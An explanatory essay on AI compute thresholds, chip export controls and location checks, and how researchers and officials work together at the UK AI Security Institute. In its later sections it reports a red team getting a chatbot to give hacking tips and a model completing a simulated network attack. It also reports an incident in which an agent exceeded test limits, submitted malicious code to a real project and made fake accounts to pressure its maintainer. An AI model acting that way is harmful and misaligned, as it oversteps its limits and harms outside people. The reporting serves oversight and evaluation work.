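In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to Chinese organisations, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a cloud provider. Lennart Heim, who trained as a computer engineer, and Janet Egan, a former Australian government official, proposed that cloud providers identify customers who use very large amounts of compute, much as banks have to identify theirs. President Biden's executive order on AI included a similar requirement for foreign customers in October 2023. Sastry and colleagues, who include Heim and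 Egan, use the proposal as an example and note that several groups had suggested the idea before the order, though that doesn't prove that the White House took it from any of them. The proposal needed technical knowledge to work out how much rented compute was worrying, and policy knowledge to find a legal model that companies already knew how to follow.

### How much compute did one model take?

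The six operations in the rule of thumb for training compute come from two steps. For each token, or fragment of text, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta published the figures for its Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights (also called parameters) and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

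6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks. Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in its frontier AI law later that year. Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk, but it falls below California's threshold.

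The formula is simple enough for a staffer to use, but it's easy to put the wrong number into it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the total number of weights gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the EU threshold. But the model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only 37 billion weights for each token, so the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold. A machine learning researcher would spot the mistake at once, but a lawyer who learned the formula from a briefing could easily miss it.

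Lawyers also ask the researchers what counts as training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that besides the final run, companies use compute to run experiments, generate training text and train models they never release. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an older model's abilities with 3% of that model's training compute. If a law counts only the small model's final run, a developer can do most of the computing in steps the law doesn't count. California's law at least counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run.

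### Why does a fixed threshold age?

A threshold written in FLOP goes out of date because developers keep using more compute, so it covers more and more models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator who expected to examine a few exceptional models would then have many to examine, and many of those would be ordinary by that time.

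The threshold also misses models it was meant to catch, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until it needs only 10²⁵ FLOP |
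|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | About 3 years 4 months |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²² | About 7 months |

Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and tests become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend. A critic argued that the growth rate in one of Ho's papers could be as much as nine times too high, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho also says the best guess might change from day to day.

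A legislator can't write a range of 2 to 50 into a bill, but can use it to decide how often to review the threshold. A review every three years would be adequate only if the slowest estimate is right. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and California's technology department must recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. Given Ho's range, yearly reviews seem about right, though they could still be too slow.

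Falling prices make a fixed threshold outdated sooner in practice. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, so the hardware cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run falls by about a third a year. If Ho's tenfold estimate also holds, the cost of training a model to a given level of ability would fall about fifteenfold a year.

An official may confuse this figure with the fall in the cost of running existing models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of running a model to reach a given test score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent. The cost of running models affects how many people can afford to use a dangerous ability, while the cost of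 training affects how many can build a model that has it. A law that licenses developers would not address the cost of use.

Biden's order also set a threshold for hardware, requiring companies to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The largest known AI data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If the whole centre trained one model at 40% of its top speed, which is typical of large training runs, it would reach that total in about two days.

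### Two numbers and a redesigned chip

A manufacturer read the October 2022 export controls more carefully than officials expected. The officials wanted to keep the chips used in large AI data centres from China without banning gaming chips. Engineers could tell them that the two differ in how fast they exchange data with other chips. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results. If the links between them are slow, the processors sit idle.

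The Commerce Department controlled chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and reach a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but 624 × 8 is also 4,992, so a company can't lower the score by quoting a different type of arithmetic. The A100's links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The chip met the conditions for both score and link speed, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell it to China.

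Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor and score of 4,992 but slower links, cut to 400 gigabytes a second. Since the rule required both conditions, the A800 fell outside it. Nvidia did the same to its next chip, the H100, and called the result the H800. DeepSeek then trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using software that exchanged much of the data while the processors were calculating. The slower links evidently didn't stop DeepSeek, though one successful model doesn't show how much time or money it lost because of them.

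In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition on link speed and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more. Officials expected sellers to get around this limit by offering smaller chips that buyers could use in larger numbers, so they also set a threshold for performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The new rule covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. Half an A100 would score only 2,496 but have the same density, so the rule would cover it. Lighter restrictions applied to a lower band, which included many chips that scored 2,400 or more and some smaller, fairly dense ones.

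| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

After the revision, Nvidia introduced the H20, which scored 32 points below the lower band. It is slow at arithmetic but has a lot of fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for it despite its low score.

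Nvidia broke no law with the A800 or the H20. Manufacturers can use a precise limit to work out both what they can sell and what to change to stay within it. An official drafting the limit could have asked a chip designer which of the two numbers was easier to change. The designer would probably have said the speed of the links, because Nvidia could reduce it without redesigning the processor. A vaguer rule would have been harder to design around, but it would also have left honest exporters unsure what they could sell.

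### Can an official find out where a chip is?

These rules only work if chips stay where the exporter sent them. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers have taken $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

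One way to check on a chip is to time its answers. Suppose a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends a random number to a chip that a Malaysian company bought:

1. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
2. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and finds that the reply took 10 milliseconds.
3. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal is faster, so the message covered at most 3,000 km there and back.
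4. The chip is therefore within 1,500 km. The Chinese mainland is about 2,000 km away, so the chip isn't there.

Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, and busy networks add further delay. These delays can make a chip that is where it should be seem too far away, but they can't make a distant chip seem closer than it is. A smuggler couldn't get around the check by leaving a device in Malaysia that forwards the request to a chip in China, because the detour would take too long.

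*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that anyone who extracts a chip's key could make another chip answer in its place. A smuggler could then leave the second chip in Malaysia and ship the original to China. The timing of a chip's answers also shows only where the chip is, not who is using it or for what.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treat verifying a chip's location, user and use as separate problems, and look for checks that could be running within about a year. They stress that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has few staff for the job, so they favour methods in which exporters and accredited auditors do much of the checking.

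Checking how chips are used is much harder than checking where they are. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector walking through a data centre will see no physical difference between a permitted calculation and a forbidden one. Researchers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in the chips or nearby equipment that report or restrict what the chips do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes some that would measure the size of a computing job without revealing its contents, and notes that not all of them need a new chip design.

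The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a programmable device alongside the chip that could block forbidden jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a version for location checks would take one or two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Those chips would have to be found first, and smuggled ones are the hardest to find.

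### What did the engineers tell Congress?

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, is an unusual policy practitioner because he used to be a particle physicist and has designed chips. In May 2025 he told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources also said that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres in a similar way.

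About ten days later, Foster and seven other members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify the location of exported AI chips (Reuters, 2025). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave a different account of what Nvidia's representatives thought in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays. He said they had worked through the technical questions with him and responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

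Foster's account of the private conversation is partisan, since he sponsors the bill, but it is plausible. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). The two statements may also both be true, because the association speaks for many companies, and something Nvidia can easily do might be difficult for a smaller one. They may also use "feasible" differently, since it can mean that a method works in a laboratory or that it works on a million chips whose owners want it to fail.

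This was a technical discussion between engineers and a legislator who could follow it, which is roughly what a pairing tries to arrange. Foster learned what the company could build, but from engineers whose employer had reasons not to repeat it in public. Most of his colleagues don't have a physics degree to help them judge such an answer, so their offices need an adviser who can explain the timing check and doesn't work for a chip company.

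### Backdoors and privacy

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. The security argument against them is strong, because a hacker who steals the US government's credentials could turn off any chip the government can, including one in a hospital's data centre. Foreign customers may also refuse to buy chips that another country can switch off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown risks in its H20 chip.

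This argument applies to some functions more than others. A chip that answers a timing request reveals its rough location, which some customers would prefer to keep secret, but nobody can use the answer to stop the chip from working. Foster originally wanted to go further, telling Reuters that he also planned rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. A chip with that function does have something close to a kill switch.

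Supporters of the bill reply that it forbids such things. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites a clause that says the bill should not be read as requiring them. That is weaker than a ban, because a company that isn't required to build a kill switch may still choose to, but it does answer the claim that the bill would force Nvidia to build one. A technical researcher could easily miss the difference between "does not require" and "prohibits", which a staffer who has drafted bills would catch.

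Location checks could even benefit some buyers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that the United States has restricted sales to several countries mainly because it fears the chips will end up in China. An honest company in one of those countries has no good way to prove that its chips have stayed there. Location checks could provide that proof and strengthen the company's case for a licence.

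### Where the bill stands

In July 2026 lawmakers moved the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) linked the measures' improved prospects to a scandal that had no bearing on whether chip tracking works.

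Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The less powerful H200 is currently available there case by case. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures will probably become law if they stay in the final text, which was due within days.

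The Chip Security Act would leave most technical decisions to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be timed location signals or "periodic" inspections at the buyer's site.

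Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections may be predictable, which could let a company move chips before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors give little notice for this reason. The objection is a good one, and the department could address it in the detailed rules.

The department must also use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the bill becomes law, and this requirement may matter more. Read literally, it excludes a better method that engineers finish six months later. Officials will still have to decide what is feasible when they write the rules, and companies will again know more than they do. Six firms that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments have backed the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They can supply some of the missing expertise, although they presumably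 hope to sell the tracking.

### The case against relying on compute

Training compute has always been a proxy for what a model can do. Epoch AI still considers it useful because models trained with more compute tend to do better on tests. But the relationship has weakened. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable GPT-5.

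Small specialised models are also a problem for compute thresholds. Biden's order set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a separate one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. In February 2024 one biological model seemed to have passed the lower threshold, while no publicly known model of any kind had reached the general one. The order's drafters evidently knew that one threshold wouldn't be enough, but other subjects that have no threshold of their own could need one for the same reason.

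Models can also get better answers by computing for longer each time someone uses them, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. People disagree about how much this matters. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the extra cost of use may not last, because the price of a given ability falls so quickly. If so, abilities that only rich users can afford today will soon be cheap, and a law that covers only training will not address them. Export controls are less affected by this problem, since a country needs chips to run models as well as to train them.

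A weakness of export controls is that they give China a reason to make its own chips. After Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023, some critics concluded that the controls had sped this up. Others replied that China had been working towards independence in chipmaking long before 2022. Sastry and colleagues report both views without choosing between them, and add that commentators doubted whether the US government was enforcing the controls effectively.

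Compute controls also carry political risks. If companies need permission to use large amounts of compute, whoever grants it has a great deal of power, and established companies may handle the paperwork more easily than new ones. Regulators who collect details of every large training run become targets for spies. To reduce these risks, Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting private information and reviewing the controls regularly.

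These objections apply more strongly to some uses of compute thresholds than others. Suppose a law requires a developer to notify the government and run safety tests once a model's training compute passes 10²⁶ FLOP. If the model is harmless, the developer loses some time and the tests reveal the mistake. If the law instead bans models above the threshold, the developer loses the whole model and nobody finds out that it was harmless. Either law would miss a dangerous model below the threshold, so somebody also has to test models below it.

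## How do machine learning researchers and civil servants work together in government AI institutes?

The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models for the British government. It has about 200 staff, over half of them technical, according to its 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*. Its researchers and officials have to work together because neither group alone can turn a model test into advice for a minister.

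### Getting researchers onto the payroll

In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He recalls that the pace of development surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which carries a New York Times report. In November 2023 he announced the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park. Its co-founder and chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining.

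The institute needed researchers quickly, but British civil servants are normally hired through open competition. The AI specialists it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the institute took the problem to the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring and can legally allow exceptions. They agreed on a "class approval", which let the institute appoint a small number of people to certain kinds of job without seeking approval for each person. In return, the institute had to give candidates technical and behavioural interviews and report whom it hired. The Commission raised the limit as the institute's reporting improved, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

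The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 of the institute's appointments over about six months, including research engineers, software engineers and a head of alignment. All were 24-month temporary appointments. Pay Band 2 is the civil service's band for directors, so a research engineer can be in the same band as an official who runs a directorate. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

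According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, technical jobs are open to almost all nationalities, but policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. Some jobs also need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. A researcher who has just moved to Britain may therefore be able to test a model but not read the intelligence behind a minister's concerns about it.

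### Two leaders of equal rank

At the AI Security Institute, the chief research officer leads on science and the director leads on policy, national security and operations. They are equals and share responsibility for the institute's strategy and reputation. The director has to give ministers advice they can act on, and the two work together to keep it technically sound. The chief research officer also advises ministers directly, according to the job advert *Chief Research Officer*. A minister can therefore question the person responsible for the science instead of relying on an official's summary.

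Some people have worked on both sides. Oliver Ilott moved from the prime minister's private office to run the institute, then became the science department's interim director general for AI (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Giving one person both roles is quick, but it revives Snow's worry about relying on one scientific adviser, though Leung had a hundred technical colleagues who could check the evidence.

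### From a model to a minister

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release because of its hacking abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and news reports show how the test of this model turned into advice. They mostly identify the organisations that made each decision, not the individuals:

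1. The institute had already chosen the risk. It had tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023 and had made its tests harder as models improved.
2. Anthropic decided to provide the model. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get it for safety testing.
3. The institute's researchers designed the tests. In the main one, The Last Ones, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They estimate that this would take a person 20 hours.
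4. They ran the test ten times. Mythos finished the attack in three attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.
5. The institute interpreted the result. It concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.
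6. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre.
7. Ministers decided what the government would do. Two days later, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, wrote to business leaders that AI models were becoming capable of work that used to need rare expertise.

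Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The width of that range may not matter much to a minister, since even at 7% an attacker who can keep trying would need only about 14 attempts on average. The absence of defenders matters more, because it affects which organisations should worry.

AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's cyber range in full. He later clarified that the range simulated only a corporate network, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. It isn't clear who prompted the clarification, but a minister with researchers on staff can easily get that kind of correction.

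Narayan also said, "We've taken action based on our findings", but did not specify the action. The most visible action this could refer to is the letter to businesses, which techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) links to the institute's results. Ministers might have written it anyway, since Anthropic had already announced that the model was dangerous. In Washington, the treasury secretary summoned bank chiefs the same week. The test's clearest contribution was to give ministers an independent check on a company's claim about its own product, which they could not otherwise have judged.

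Anthropic soon gave the institute a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, the increase could easily be chance. But the new version also completed the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, three times, which no model had done before.

### Which question does the test answer?

The same researchers also measure how quickly models' hacking abilities are improving. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, they limit each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that they can compare new models with old ones. In November 2025, they estimated that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability doubled every eight months. By February 2026, their estimate was 4.7 months, a rate at which task length grows almost sixfold in a year instead of almost tripling.

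This figure is useful to an official planning next year's cyber defence budget. It would mislead an official who wants to know what an attacker can do today, because an attacker can pay for more tokens. The simulated attacks, which allowed up to 100 million tokens, are better evidence of that. A researcher who doesn't know what the official has to decide could easily supply the wrong figure, and the official would have no reason to suspect it.

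Even the limited test has few tasks left that are hard enough to challenge models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six on every attempt. The institute is now building simulations with active defences.

Advice to companies is less formal. Xander Davies leads a team that tries to get models to answer questions they should refuse. The team recently got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours. It tells the company what it found, and the company tries to fix the problem and reports back, but the company decides for itself whether the fix is good enough for release.

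### What one researcher did there

Geoffrey Irving led safety research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before starting at the institute in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalls asking, before he accepted the job, what he would do if other people were already covering evaluations. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics.

He describes the next two years in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote shortly before leaving in 2026 for family reasons. In his first few days, colleagues asked him to help word the Seoul commitments and check the technical details. Ilott and Leung write in *Our First Year* that sixteen AI companies made these commitments in May 2024, promising to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models.

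At first, about 80% of Irving's technical advice was on a narrow subject, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The other 20% covered everything from the statistics of evaluations to how fast AI might progress. The proportions gradually reversed, until about 20% was on alignment and 80% was spread across most of the institute's research teams. His promotion from research director to chief scientist may explain the change, since it would broaden almost anyone's work. Irving may also have learned more about what the government needed, or officials may have learned what to ask him.

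Irving also thinks friction with the rest of government fell over time, because officials gave the institute more freedom as it produced results. The hiring exception supports this, since the Commission relaxed its limit as its confidence grew. Westgarth, in *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country*, describes working on AI policy in the institute's parent department less favorably. He repeatedly watched good proposals "ground to dust" there. Both accounts could be accurate if the institute had freedoms that the rest of the department lacked.

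Irving is not neutral, since he is staying on as an adviser and invites readers to apply for jobs in both pieces. But he admits to one mistake, which makes his account more credible. He had assumed that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside AI companies, and now calls this "a bad take".

Outside assessments are also fairly positive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective, citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found, the testing software it shares and the talent it has attracted. But much of their evidence comes from the government's own publications, and it mostly measures the institute's activity. Nobody has compared British AI policy with what ministers would have decided without the institute.

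### Access depends on other people

The UK AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

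The White House soon dropped the request, according to an October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. The institute took less time than that to publish its first results on Mythos, so a gap this long could cover the whole period when a warning would be most useful.

Ilott and Leung reported in 2024 that the government planned to give the institute a legal basis, but two years later the institute still couldn't compel a company to share a model. Parliament could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain. That would help if the company itself didn't want to share its model, but an American company would still find it hard to defy its own government and might release the model in Britain later.

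Researchers at a government institute can have access to a model without having access to everything about it. The AI Security Institute says on its *About* page that it has "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development, but The New York Times reported that its researchers don't receive information about how companies train and create the leading models. The institute may get some explanations but not the full details, and outsiders can't tell how much it is missing.

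The institute's dependence on companies could make it more lenient with them, though so far it has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its staff may also want jobs in the industry later, which could have the same effect. Sunak has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the role. Researchers on two-year contracts will face the same question much sooner after leaving, and for many of them the obvious next employer is a company whose models they have tested.

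### Can government researchers publish bad news?

In November 2026 the institute's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI abilities could outpace people's ability to control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham's office published the letter the next day, and he quoted it to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He kept the directors' caveat that they "remain highly uncertain", although such caveats often disappear before advice reaches the public.

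This was bad news for AI companies but not for Burnham, who wanted an international agreement on AI and could use the letter to argue for one. It therefore shows that the institute can publish a warning the prime minister agrees with. The Mythos results are a slightly harder test because officials were hoping at the time to persuade Anthropic to expand in Britain, but the results also supported Anthropic's reason for holding the model back.

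The best evidence of the institute's candour is how it handled its own mistake. In July 2026, AI agents went beyond the limits of one of its tests. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, staff had switched off some safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, but had not explicitly told them what they must not do online. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published by the institute, reports that one agent, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute stopped the tests, briefed the authorities and published an account. An organisation that wanted only to protect its reputation would have revealed less, although the story might have come out anyway because outsiders were involved.

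Ilott and Leung explain that the institute doesn't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. They add that it never certifies a model as safe. Withholding a working method for making a weapon protects the public. But the institute could also withhold results to protect a minister, and readers can't tell why a result is missing.

A small parliamentary committee with security clearance could read the unpublished results in private and report whether the institute had good reasons for withholding them. But Parliament has had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked for one in July and had waited almost two months for confirmation.

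### People leave and ministers reorganise

Since August 2025, the AI Security Institute's director, chief scientist and chief technology officer have all left their full-time posts. Jade Leung stepped back for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving is also still advising the institute, so it has kept some of their knowledge.

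The researchers' 24-month terms make turnover almost certain. If nobody extends them, all 15 people on the Commission's 2025 list will leave in 2027. One advantage of short terms is that researchers arrive with recent experience and leave before it is badly out of date. But each newcomer has to learn how government works, and officials have to get used to someone new. The director is expected to serve at least three years, so the policy side may be left to remember why the researchers designed a test in a certain way.

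In February 2025 ministers also changed the institute's name, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the new partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI, which carry risks of their own. In July 2026 Burnham broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake. The move could help the AI Security Institute because it is now closer to the prime minister, but it could also make it harder for the institute to publish something that embarrasses him.

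### The American and European versions

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Cabinet Office | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Size | About 200 staff, £66 million a year | About $10 million in 2026 | About 140 staff planned in 2024 |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | Can demand documents and access |
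| Fines | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Britain spends almost nine times as much as the United States, at the exchange rate the New York Times used. If each American employee cost $200,000 a year, the US centre could afford 50 people, with nothing left for other expenses such as the computing power to run tests. The centre is also exposed to politics. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" as Britain did. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a separate body, made the request to withhold models from Britain, so the centre isn't the only part of the US government that decides who tests which models.

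The EU's AI Office has fewer staff than the British institute but much more power. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask for documents, test general-purpose models itself, and restrict or recall them. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to fine the models' developers. These powers change what researchers and officials have to learn from each other. A British researcher can send a company a worrying result and ask for a fix. But if a European test might lead to a fine, the company's lawyers will attack the method, so the office's engineers and lawyers need to agree on what would count as proof before they run the test. Companies may also volunteer less to a body that can punish them.

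A law protects the AI Office from sudden changes better than an agreement with companies would, but politicians can still amend the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and giving the AI Office more responsibility. The European Parliament and member states had to approve the changes, a slower process than a prime minister's reorganisation or a request from the White House.

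### Evaluators inside the companies

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a proposal in the US Congress that would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It is part of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. On-site evaluators could see how a company trains its models, which the British researchers reportedly can't, and wouldn't have to wait for the company to send a finished model.

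AI evaluators stationed at a company would spend every day with its engineers and might come to see its problems as the engineers do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each one stays at a site. AI evaluators could rotate too, but each company's systems take time to learn, so moving people too often would leave them dependent on the company's explanations. Evaluators who found a dangerous ability could also do little about it without colleagues in government who knew which legal power applied and which minister had to sign off.

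## What do technical and policy researchers gain by writing papers together?

Technical researchers get problems to work on that matter to someone with a decision to make, and policy researchers find out which of their proposals nobody yet knows how to carry out. Unlike researchers and officials at a government institute, people who write a policy paper together often have different employers, but they still have to agree on the wording, or at least on who is responsible for it. The policy researchers are mostly think-tank analysts, academics and lawyers. Governments more often commission or review the papers than help write them.

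### How 59 people wrote one report

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes in unusual detail how it was written. The project began with a short paper on trust in AI and a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The 35 participants came from universities, AI companies and civil society, but only 14 of them became authors. After a first round of writing, the five lead authors recruited people with expertise that the workshop had lacked.

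Specialists drafted the parts they knew about, such as secure chips, and revised them as comments came in. Outside reviewers checked particular portions for clarity and accuracy, but nobody formally peer reviewed the whole report. This divides the work efficiently, but it may leave nobody responsible for checking claims that depend on several sections.

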